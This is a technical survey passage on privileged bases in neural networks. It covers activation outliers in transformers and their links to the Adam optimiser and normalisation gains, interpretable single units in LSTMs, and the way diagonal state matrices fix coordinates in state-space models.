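Tim Dettmers found that certain residual-stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. To follow up on this, Elhage and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter transformer with 1,280 channels and counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. Over a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 channels, and the outliers grew through the network's layers. The kurtosis was far above 3 in the stored basis and almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation.

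They first replaced LayerNorm with a norm that doesn't subtract the mean and has one learned scale for the whole vector, so it acts the same way in every rotated basis. The new model performed as well as the old one, and the tails of its activation distribution were about as heavy or slightly heavier. So neither subtracting the mean nor learning a separate scale for each coordinate was necessary for the outliers.

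Another hypothesis was that keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might help a network by reducing rounding error, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the residual stream of the trained single-scale model and adjusted its weights to match. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, rose on average by much less than it varies between random starting points. However, rounding could still have affected the gradients during training.

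They therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every layer read from and wrote to the residual stream through the same rotation, while in the other, each read and each write had its own rotation. Each rotation was next to a weight matrix that could absorb it, so the models could compute the same functions as the original. Both performed essentially as well as the original and had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream.

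In the shared-rotation model, the outliers formed along the axes in which the layers stored their weights, rather than the stream's own axes. Elhage and colleagues measured the activations after the rotation, just before they entered an MLP, and found tails about as heavy as in the original model. With independent rotations, the tails at this point were small and appeared mostly in early layers. A single layer can therefore produce a weak preference for its own axes, but strong outliers seem to need many layers that share the same axes.

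This fits Adam well, because Adam scales each stored weight separately. But Elhage and colleagues arrived at Adam by elimination, as the strongest remaining operation they knew of that depends on the axes. They didn't train a model with a different optimiser, and they wrote that some unidentified mechanism could also be involved.

### Changing the optimiser

In a 2024 post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so its lack of outliers can't be due to a shorter run.

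This result comes from one small model, although they call it conclusive. Besides treating the axes differently from Adam, SGD has no adaptive scaling, so the result leaves open whether any form of adaptive scaling produces outliers, or only scaling that the optimiser applies along the stored axes.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, separated the effect of adaptive scaling from the effect of the axes it acts along. They used an optimiser called SOAP, which rotates the weights into a basis computed from the gradients, applies a variant of Adam there and rotates back. The scaling is still adaptive and per-coordinate, but along different axes. In transformers of about 130 million parameters, SOAP greatly reduced the outliers. The same rotation also reduced them with AdaFactor, another optimiser that scales weights separately.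 The models in this comparison had no learned gains in their normalisation layers, so the gains can't explain the difference.

He and colleagues also made Adam less adaptive by raising ε, which makes the division matter less, especially for weights with small gradients. This reduced outliers, as did lowering the learning rate. In an image classifier that SGD and Adam trained at similar speeds, SGD again produced fewer outliers. In their mathematical breakdown of how outliers grow, most of the growth comes from terms of higher order in the learning rate, which helps explain why large steps matter so much.

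*From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports similar results using OrthoAdam, an optimiser that applies Adam in a rotated basis, and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. In GPT-2 models with 60 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together lowered kurtosis from 77.9–351.0 to 3.0–7.3 without making the predictions worse. The two largest models ended at 3.1 and 3.0, about the value for a random basis.

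Giving up Adam altogether can slow training, as the 16-fold increase in steps suggests. One reason, according to Milligan's master's thesis (2026), is that some tokens are far more common than others, which makes gradient descent fail but doesn't affect Adam. Milligan also finds that the choice of basis can either improve or destroy Adam's performance. The rotated models of 2023 trained as well as the original, but their rotations acted only where layers meet the residual stream. Rotating the entire list of weights also mixes weights from different layers, and Singh cites work in which random rotations of this kind made Adam train transformers worse.

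### Separating the optimiser from the gains

Researchers had earlier attributed outliers to the learned gains of normalisation layers. He et al. compared several of these layers under Adam, including a version of RMSNorm with no learned parameters. Outliers appeared with all of them, and kurtosis was highest with the parameter-free RMSNorm. This result and the single-scale model of 2023 are good evidence that outliers can form under Adam without per-channel gains.

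Normalisation matters even without gains. He and colleagues designed a block that has no ordinary normalisation layers, gives each block's output less weight and limits attention scores by other means. They measured kurtosis after first averaging each channel's squared values over the inputs. This kurtosis is 1 if all channels have the same typical size and equals the number of channels if one channel dominates completely. A random rotation of a wide layer gives a value between 1 and about 3. At 7 billion parameters, the standard design had an average kurtosis above 600, while the new one never exceeded 10 and reached the same loss.

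He and colleagues changed both the optimiser and the blocks in smaller models with 125 million parameters. Switching from Adam to SOAP at the same learning rate lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 with standard blocks, and from 12.0 to 1.2 with the new blocks. Both the optimiser and the architecture therefore contribute. An RMSNorm without gains can't favour an axis by itself, but it can apparently amplify a bias towards particular axes that Adam has introduced.

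The gains mattered with a different optimiser. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They varied the optimiser, replaced the per-channel gains of RMSNorm with a single scale, and added a learned matrix between the embedding and the rest of the network. This matrix can be folded into other weights after training, but during training it lets the embedding and the residual stream use different axes.

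| Optimiser for most weights | Optimiser for embeddings | Gains | Added embedding matrices | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | One per channel | No | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | One per channel | No | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Muon | One per channel | No | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | One per channel | Yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | Single scale | No | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | Single scale | Yes | 0.04 |

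Replacing Adam with Muon everywhere except the embeddings lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%. Replacing the embeddings' optimiser as well lowered it to about a fifth of its original value, so the embeddings are a substantial source of outliers. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, arguing that Adam's running average of squared gradients is one cause of anisotropic embeddings, which are spread unevenly over the available directions.

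Among the models trained with Adam on the embeddings and Muon elsewhere, using a single scale instead of separate gains reduced excess kurtosis from 1,575.12 to 66.69 without the added matrices and from 703.23 to 0.04 with them. These comparisons are the clearest measurement of what the gains contribute. They agree with the algebra above, since separate gains make the path of training depend on the axes even when the optimiser itself does not depend on them.

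These results also complicate the claim that Adam is the sole cause of outliers. Excess kurtosis was still 361.35 when Muon also trained the embeddings, whereas it stayed near 0 in the SGD model of Caples and Neuhaus. The two studies differ in model size, data and optimiser, so they don't settle how much gains matter without Adam. Park and colleagues didn't combine Adam with the single scale, but outliers persisted in the experiments of Elhage and He, which did. Adam can therefore produce outliers without separate gains, and separate gains can sustain them when Muon replaces Adam in most of the network.

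Park and colleagues then trained their full design on one trillion tokens, and excess kurtosis stayed near zero throughout. After compression to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam on the same amount of text.

### Do outlier coordinates carry readable content?

There is little direct evidence that outlier coordinates have human-readable meanings. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that outlier channels align with features found by sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once), but they give no figures. There is better evidence for the small advantage of stored axes that de Varda and colleagues found for linguistic properties, but it concerns the best coordinate for each property, whether or not that coordinate is an outlier.

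Structure related to content can also exist without favouring any coordinate. In a 2026 post, Guda took the direction associated with the token a model predicts and found the directions perpendicular to it along which activations varied most between prompts. Continuously scrambling the leading group of these directions changed the first generated token in 64% of prompts, while scrambling a random set of 12 directions typically left the first 20 or so tokens unchanged. The directions Guda found depend on the model's prediction, whereas outlier coordinates are fixed.

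Other evidence also suggests that outliers regulate the size of other quantities. Some outliers appear on only a few tokens, usually the first token or punctuation that separates parts of the text. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) attributes them to unusually large weights in the MLPs, which produce very large activations on these tokens. The tokens' keys then match the queries of other tokens strongly, so the softmax gives them most of the attention, even if they have little to do with the text. A head that has no useful information to contribute can attend to such a token, called an attention sink, and add almost nothing to the stream.

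Outliers that persist across tokens also seem to carry little information. He et al. found that the layers with the most extreme outliers were those in which different inputs had the most similar activations. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the worst layer's kurtosis peaked above 1,000 and the average correlation between inputs peaked above 0.8, at about the same point in training. A constant outlier can make activations similar without helping to distinguish inputs. If one of 100 coordinates is always 20 and the rest are independent random values of typical size 1, two unrelated vectors have a cosine similarity of about 400/499, or 0.8.

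*TWEO* (2026) goes further and argues that extreme outliers are mechanical products of training and don't depend on the data at all. If so, the most extreme values carry no readable content, although a coordinate could still carry information in its smaller variations. The paper's supplementary experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B separate the effects of the trained weights, the embedding layer and the input.

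The models of Park and colleagues provide a test of whether a network needs outliers. At full precision, the Adam model and the outlier-free model scored 41.5 and 41.4 on the ten benchmarks, and the outlier-free model predicted text slightly better. The outlier-free model still had attention sinks, but the large values in their queries and keys were spread over many channels instead of a few. Attention scores for most non-sink tokens were strongly negative in the Adam model and more balanced in the outlier-free model. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so both models could direct attention to the sink. A network can therefore produce a sink with or without concentrating large values on particular axes.

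## Gates in LSTMs and the single units found in them

Researchers found coordinates with readable meanings in recurrent networks years before they studied outliers in transformers. A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from step to step. The best known is the long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Its memory is a vector of cells, and each cell has its own gates, which are numbers computed from the input that control what enters the cell, what stays and what leaves. The gates could explain why single cells are readable, but so could tanh, an activation function that a standard LSTM also applies to every cell.

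### One cell over three steps

At step t, the network receives an input vector xₜ and its own previous output hₜ₋₁, called the hidden state. It computes three gates and a candidate value zₜ for every cell, then updates the cells cₜ and the hidden state:

fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)

iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)

oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)

zₜ = tanh(W_z xₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ

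hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The sigmoid function σ gives values between 0 and 1, tanh gives values between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate f sets how much of the old content stays, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell reaches the hidden state.

Suppose a cell stores the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, with positive values for plural. The network reads "boys near Pat" and must then choose between "greet" and "greets". The cell starts at 0.50, left over from earlier text. With invented gate values, the three steps are:

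| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New cell value | Output gate | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| near | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.95 × 0.77 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Pat | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.95 × 0.74 + 0.05 × (−0.90) = 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

"Pat" is singular and produces a strongly negative candidate, but the input gate is almost closed, so the cell stays positive. With the gate values from the first step, the cell would have ended at −0.74, the wrong sign for a plural subject.

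### Which changes of basis the cell allows

Let F be the diagonal matrix of forget gates and A a change of basis for the cells. The original network turns the memory c into Fc, so an equivalent network in the new basis must turn Ac into AFc, using its own diagonal matrix F′. This requires F′A = AF, the same condition as for learned gains. If the forget gates all differ, A can therefore reorder and rescale the cells but can't mix them.

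After a rotation, the forgetting step would have to move content from one cell to another, which separate gates can't do. The recurrent matrix U_z moves content between cells, but the output gate scales that content before the matrix is applied, and the input gate scales it afterwards. Since the gates change with the input, no fixed matrix can produce the right mixture at every step.

Removing both tanh functions from an LSTM separates the effect of the gates from that of tanh. Multiplying a cell's row of W_z, U_z and b_z by any non-zero number a then multiplies the cell and its hidden state by a. Dividing the matching columns of the matrices applied to the hidden state by a leaves the network's output unchanged. An LSTM without tanh therefore allows reorderings and non-zero rescalings, as the product in a transformer's gated MLP does.

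Restoring tanh rules out most of the rescalings. For small c, tanh(c) is about c − c³/3, so tanh(ac) is about ac − a³c³/3. This is a fixed multiple of tanh(c) only if a³ = a, so a rescaling must use 1 or −1. A sign flip works because tanh(−c) = −tanh(c). The standard cell therefore allows only signed permutations.

The tanh on the output would rule out mixing cells even if all the gates were constant. The power series of tanh(a₁c₁ + a₂c₂) contains products such as c₁²c₂, which can't occur in any weighted sum of tanh(c₁) and tanh(c₂). In a standard LSTM, either the gating or the output tanh would therefore be enough to prevent rotation. The sigmoids inside the gates matter less, because multiplying the cells by any factors that differ between them has the same effect.

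The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, has no separate memory. It updates its hidden state with

hₜ = uₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − uₜ) ⊙ zₜ

where u is the update gate and the candidate z again comes from a tanh. A second gate, the reset gate, scales the old state before it enters the candidate. The same argument applies, so the GRU also allows signed permutations, and rescalings as well if the tanh is removed.

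### One gate shared by all cells

Now suppose that every cell has the same forget gate f. Setting f′ = f satisfies the condition for every matrix A. If the cells also share the input and output gates and there is no tanh, the whole update keeps its form in the new basis:

Acₜ = fₜ(Acₜ₋₁) + iₜ(Azₜ)

W_z becomes AW_z, b_z becomes Ab_z and U_z becomes AU_zA⁻¹. The output layer's weights and the weights that compute the gates from the hidden state are multiplied on the right by A⁻¹. A can then be any invertible matrix, including any rotation.

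The gates in this network still depend on the input and multiply the memory at every step, but they don't favour any axes. Gates fix the basis when they differ between cells. In an intermediate design, where each group of 64 cells shares its gates, cells can mix freely within a group but not across groups.

Input-dependent processing can leave the basis free even when it is more complicated than a shared gate. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (2016) describes a recurrent network without activation functions, in which each input symbol selects its own full matrix and offset. Those matrices can absorb any change of basis, and the paper uses this freedom to divide a 216-dimensional state into 27 directions that directly affect the next prediction and 189 that don't. The paper attributes the lack of this freedom in other recurrent networks to their nonlinearity, but by the argument above, separate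 gates would also remove it.

### Quotation marks and line lengths

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They then coloured the text by the value of a single cell. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and fell slowly with every character until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments or strings, or in the brackets after an "if". Another cell's value rose with the indentation of the code.

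The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, even though training sent gradients back over only 100 characters at a time. A forget gate close to 1 makes this possible. Karpathy and colleagues found several cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so these cells added up their inputs and lost very little.

These cells were the first evidence from real text that an LSTM learns such long-range trackers, but they are weak evidence that the stored axes are special. The paper doesn't give the share of cells that were readable. Karpathy informally estimated about 5%, and he couldn't interpret a large portion of the rest. A search through hundreds of cells could find some readable ones even if readable directions were scattered at random. The experiment also included no interventions on the cells, so it doesn't show whether the network relied on them.

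### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a multiplicative LSTM, a variant of the standard design, with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network learned only to predict the next byte of text. They then fitted a linear classifier to its final cell values to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier had an L1 penalty, which favours solutions that use few coordinates, and OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that it used surprisingly few units. One of these units closely tracked sentiment.

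A threshold on this single unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The distribution of the unit's values had two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at 1 during text generation, the network wrote favourable reviews, and at −1 it wrote unfavourable ones, though some of these included positive sentences.

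They concluded that almost everything the model retained about sentiment was in this one number. The accuracies don't establish that, because two units can carry the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim by training classifiers on all units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

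| Test set | All units | Without the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon product reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on one test set accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution. The network therefore holds much sentiment information in other units.

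The sentiment unit is still unusual, since it nearly matches 100 units by itself. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's inputs. It was still active while the network read each review and could have influenced the remaining units, so the deletion doesn't show that the network can do without it.

They also trained a new network from scratch and again found a strongly predictive unit, but with the opposite sign. Nvidia got the same result when it reproduced the model. Either sign is possible because flipping a cell's sign leaves the LSTM's function unchanged once the weights are adjusted. Since the unit recurred across training runs, the first one is unlikely to have been a lucky find.

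### Counting in LSTMs and GRUs

Sentiment is loosely defined, so it is hard to say exactly what a sentiment unit should do. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, used tasks with exact answers. In one, a network had to recognise strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A second task added an equal number of c's.

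An LSTM cell can count by holding its forget and input gates at 1 and using a candidate of about +1 for each *a* and −1 for each *b*. The cell returns to zero if the string has equal numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s. A GRU can't count without limit this way. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it always stays in that range. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proved that GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and no counter.

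Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with 10 coordinates on strings with up to 100 a's. The LSTM recognised matching strings with up to 256 a's. The GRU made mistakes within its training range, accepting strings with one extra b when there were more than 38 a's. On random test strings, the LSTM scored 100% on the first task and 98.6% on the second, while the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%.

Plots of the LSTM's cells show a clear counter in the first task and two in the second. The counters drift because the gates don't quite reach 1. A cell might rise by 0.99 for each a and fall by 0.98 for each b, so the LSTM eventually fails on long strings. None of the GRU's coordinates is a clear counter, although some may count within a limited range.

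Both networks have a separate gate for every coordinate and allow the same changes of basis, so the comparison shows that per-coordinate gates alone aren't enough to produce a readable counter. How the gates combine also matters. Weiss and colleagues point out that an LSTM, too, loses its unbounded single-cell counter if its input and forget gates always add up to 1. But an LSTM doesn't have to count with only one cell. Two cells that each rise by 0.5 would together keep the same count, so the networks' use of dedicated cells is learned.

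### Units for grammatical number

The most thorough causal study concerns subject-verb agreement, the task in the worked example. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) took an existing LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. They set each unit to zero in turn and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

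Only two units, 776 and 988, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance when removed, on the hard sentences where a noun between the subject and the verb differs in number from the subject. Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy on sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy" from 92.0% to 48.0%. Removing unit 988 lowered accuracy on sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy" from 87.2% to 54.2%. Removing unit 776 reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 only when it was singular. On natural sentences from a standard test set, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 had little effect.

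The gates of these units behaved much as in the worked example. The input gate opened at the subject and was close to zero at the second noun, while the forget gate stayed high until the verb. The only difference was that the input gate stayed slightly open for one word after the subject.

Lakretz and colleagues then looked for what was setting the gates and found unit 1150, whose value rose between the subject and its verb and dropped straight after the verb, even when a clause with its own verb came in between. Its connections to the forget gates of the two number units were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average connection, and its connections to their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 below. While unit 1150 is positive, these weights push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0. Removing a group of syntax-related units, including this one, made the network significantly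 worse at several of the hard tasks. This is stronger evidence than a pattern in coloured text because it connects what a cell stores, how its gates protect that value, and how the network performs when units are removed.

The same network also stores number in a distributed way. Removing either number unit hardly affected performance on simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". A linear classifier could predict the subject's number from all the other units for several words, but at the second noun its predictions became consistently wrong, because those units had switched to the new noun's number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range units. Removing them together reduced performance on the simple tasks significantly more than removing random sets of ten.

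This split may arise because each cell has its own gates. To hold a feature for many words, a cell needs a high forget gate and a low input gate, so it can't store anything new while other cells take in new information. If the feature were spread over twenty cells, none of them could store anything new in the meantime, whereas keeping it in one cell leaves the other nineteen free. A feature that matters for only a word or two occupies its cells only briefly, so spreading it out doesn't cause this problem. This explanation fits the results, but it is an inference from the equations that the experiments didn't test.

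### Meaning spread over the whole state

Most cells are harder to interpret than the number units. Earlier work had found some interpretable patterns in hidden states among considerable noise, so Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, a tool for searching for such patterns. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a single input word generally changes almost every unit, and that each unit responds to many words. The paper therefore groups words and units together instead of assigning a meaning to each unit.

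*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) interprets the state as a whole. A line attractor is a line of states where a network can come to rest. Evidence from the text moves the state along the line, so its position is a running total of that evidence. The paper warns that focusing on a few interpretable units may give a misleading account of how a network works.

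The line attractor and the sentiment unit are compatible. In both accounts, sentiment is close to a single number, but a line attractor can point in any direction, while the sentiment unit is one of the stored coordinates. Testing whether sentiment aligns with a coordinate requires comparing coordinates with other directions.

### What the studies compare

*Network Dissection* (2017) made this comparison for image classifiers, using the same kind of rotation test that Godfrey and colleagues later used. In AlexNet, the number of visual concepts that matched a unit fell as the rotation grew, even though the rotated layer could distinguish the images just as well.

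None of the LSTM studies described here includes such a rotation. Donnelly and Roegiest compared the sentiment unit with random sets of units, and Lakretz and colleagues used random sets as their control for groups of units. These comparisons can show that a unit stands out from other units, but not that units stand out from other directions.

A rough calculation suggests that the sentiment unit would pass. Suppose sentiment lay along a random direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, with equal noise in all directions. The typical coordinate of that direction would be 1/64, and the largest would be about 0.06. If the best direction classified 92.88% of reviews correctly, the best single coordinate would classify about 53% correctly, far below the observed 92.30%. Real activations are correlated and some vary much more than others, so this calculation isn't a substitute for rotating the trained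 network. Donnelly and Roegiest found other single units that rivalled the sentiment unit, which would be very unlikely if the noise were equal and the direction random.

The studies also don't show that the gates are the cause, because every LSTM in them has tanh functions, which restrict the basis on their own. The optimiser may also have an influence. Radford and colleagues used Adam, and Karpathy and colleagues used RMSProp, both of which scale each weight's update separately. Weiss and colleagues used SGD, so dedicated counting cells can form without adaptive scaling.

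One could test this directly by training LSTMs without tanh functions, all with the same optimiser, and giving some a separate gate for each cell and others a single gate for all cells. Comparing the cells against randomly rotated directions in both groups would show how much the separate gates contribute.

### What xLSTM kept

*xLSTM* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2024) scaled LSTMs up to compete with transformers as language models. It introduced two new cells, which treat the basis quite differently.

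The first, sLSTM, keeps a separate set of gates for each cell and the tanh on the candidate, but drops the tanh on the output. Its input and forget gates can use an exponential function instead of a sigmoid, so a new input can outweigh what the cell already holds. To keep the output within bounds, the cell divides its content by a running total of the input gates:

nₜ = fₜ ⊙ nₜ₋₁ + iₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ cₜ/nₜ

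The hidden state still allows only reorderings and sign flips, because of the tanh on the candidate. If the input gate is exponential, the memory can also be rescaled, since adding log a to a cell's input-gate bias multiplies both c and n by a and leaves c/n unchanged. The recurrent connections run only within groups of cells called heads, so a reordering must keep the cells of each head together.

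The second cell, mLSTM, replaces the vector of cells with a matrix C. At each step it stores a value vector v under a key vector k, and a query vector q later retrieves it:

Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜvₜkₜᵀ

Each head has one forget gate and one input gate. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) expresses the forgetting step as multiplication by fₜ times the identity matrix, which commutes with every change of basis. Multiplying all the keys by any invertible matrix A and all the queries by the transpose of A⁻¹ therefore leaves their dot products and everything the memory returns unchanged.

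The values have less freedom, because mLSTM keeps an output gate with a separate number for each coordinate. As with squeeze-and-excitation blocks, this gate allows only reorderings and rescalings of the retrieved vector. The memory matrix therefore has a privileged basis for its rows, which correspond to the coordinates of the values, but not for its columns, which correspond to the coordinates of the keys.

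Beck and colleagues made these changes to increase storage and allow parallel training, not to affect interpretability. One of their standard layouts has 42 mLSTM blocks and six sLSTM blocks, so most of its memory has shared forget gates, much like the scalar decay in Mamba-2, a later state-space model. Single readable cells like those in older LSTMs could still form in the sLSTM blocks, but there is no architectural reason to expect them along the key axes of the mLSTM memory.

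## When a diagonal state matrix fixes the coordinates of the hidden state

State-space models carry a memory from step to step, as LSTMs do, but they apply no activation function to it. The simplest ones compute

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Buₜ

yₜ = Chₜ

where uₜ is the input at step t, yₜ is the output and hₜ is the state, a vector of N state coordinates. The state matrix A carries the old state forward, B writes the input into the state, and C reads the output from it. Many models make A diagonal, so that it multiplies each state coordinate by its own number, as an LSTM's forget gates do. Since no activation function acts on the state, any limit on its basis must come from A or from the way the model computes B and C.

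### The same outputs in every basis

Let P be any invertible matrix, and describe the state by gₜ = Phₜ instead of hₜ. Multiplying the update by P gives

gₜ = (PAP⁻¹)gₜ₋₁ + (PB)uₜ

yₜ = (CP⁻¹)gₜ

This is a model of the same form with adjusted weights, and it gives the same output for every input. The usual name for this is a state space transformation, as Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, note. Unrolling the recurrence gives the same result. An input from k steps ago reaches the output multiplied by CAᵏB, and the new weights leave that number unchanged:

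(CP⁻¹)(PAP⁻¹)ᵏ(PB) = CAᵏB

These multipliers, one for each k, form the model's kernel. If A is a full matrix of learned weights, any invertible change of basis is allowed, so the stored coordinates are not special.

Take a state with two coordinates that decay by factors of 0.9 and 0.5 at each step, and let B and C both be (1, 1). Rotating the state by 45 degrees turns the state matrix into

[[0.7, 0.2], [0.2, 0.7]]

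and turns B and C into (0, 1.41). After a single input of 1, the two versions evolve as follows.

| Step | Original state | Rotated state | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 2 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.28, 0.99) | 1.4 |
| 3 | (0.81, 0.25) | (0.40, 0.75) | 1.06 |

In the original version, each coordinate shrinks by a constant factor. In the rotated version, the first coordinate grows even without new input, because the update adds a multiple of the second coordinate to it.

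### The axes that the eigenvalues determine

The rotated matrix still contains the two decays. It multiplies (1, 1) by 0.9 and (1, −1) by 0.5. Directions that a matrix only scales are its eigenvectors, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues. A change of basis changes the eigenvectors' coordinates but not the eigenvalues. If all N eigenvalues are different, the matrix has exactly N such directions, and a basis made of them can vary only in the order of its vectors and in their lengths and signs. The dynamics therefore determine one set of axes, the eigenbasis, which anyone with the weights can compute even if the model stores A as a full matrix in another basis.

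If both coordinates of a two-dimensional hidden state have a decay of 0.9, the state matrix is 0.9 times the identity. Every direction is then an eigenvector, and rotating the coordinates leaves the matrix unchanged, so it does not fix the coordinates of the hidden state.

Storing A as a diagonal matrix puts the hidden state in A's eigenbasis. A change of basis P must then keep A diagonal, which gives the condition already derived for learned gains: (λ′ᵢ − λⱼ)pᵢⱼ = 0, where λⱼ and λ′ᵢ are the old and new eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are distinct, P can only reorder and rescale the coordinates.

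S4, the model that made state-space layers competitive on long sequences, used a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank correction. Gupta, Gu and Berant (2022) proved in *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces* that, under mild conditions, any state space whose matrix has a full set of eigenvectors has a diagonal counterpart with the same kernel. Their model, DSS, stores only the diagonal form. It averaged 81.88% on the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with long inputs, compared with 80.21% for S4. Gu and colleagues then simplified DSS into S4D. A full matrix with the same eigenvalues would also have an eigenbasis, so neither DSS nor S4D created the eigenbasis by making the matrix diagonal.

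DSS and S4D differ in whether the coordinates of the hidden state can be rescaled. With a diagonal A, the kernel depends on B and C only through the products BₙCₙ, so doubling one entry of B and halving the matching entry of C leaves the kernel unchanged. DSS learns each product as a single number, so the coordinates can only be reordered. S4D can learn B and C separately, and in one comparison by Gu and colleagues this raised accuracy on an image task from 84.78% to 85.37%. The extra parameters change the path of training, as a foldable gain does, without enlarging the set of kernels the model can represent.

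Two models with the same eigenvalues can still train very differently. Gu and colleagues gave a diagonal model the exact eigenvalues of S4's original matrix, and its accuracy was 5.45 percentage points lower on images and 10.17 points lower on speech than with a different choice of eigenvalues. An exact conversion would also have to transform B and C, and Gupta and colleagues warn that for this matrix the converted parameters can be much larger than the originals. The equivalence between dense and diagonal models therefore holds in exact arithmetic but may be of little use when numbers are rounded.

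Almost every matrix has a full set of eigenvectors, but only if the eigenvalues can be complex. A complex eigenvalue makes the state oscillate as it decays. In a real matrix, complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, so S4D stores one complex coordinate for each pair. Multiplying that coordinate by a complex number can rotate its real and imaginary parts into each other. The dynamics therefore fix a plane for each pair of eigenvalues, but not the axes within it.

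### One basis for every input

The Mamba models let the state matrix, B and C depend on the input:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜuₜ

Each possible Aₜ is called a transition. A network could have an eigenbasis at every step and still lack a fixed one, because the eigenvectors might change from one token to the next.

*Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) shows that one fixed basis makes all of a model's transitions diagonal if and only if every pair commutes (AA′ = A′A) and each transition has a full set of eigenvectors. Rochau obtains this by applying a classical theorem of linear algebra to the set of all transitions that the model can produce.

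The condition is necessary because diagonal matrices always commute, and a change of basis doesn't affect whether two matrices commute. To see why it is sufficient, let v be an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ. If A and A′ commute, then

A(A′v) = A′(Av) = λ(A′v)

so A′v is also an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ, unless it is zero. If A has no repeated eigenvalues, its eigenvectors for λ all lie on one line, so A′v must be a multiple of v. This makes v an eigenvector of A′ as well. If A does have repeated eigenvalues, one can choose its eigenvectors to suit A′ too.

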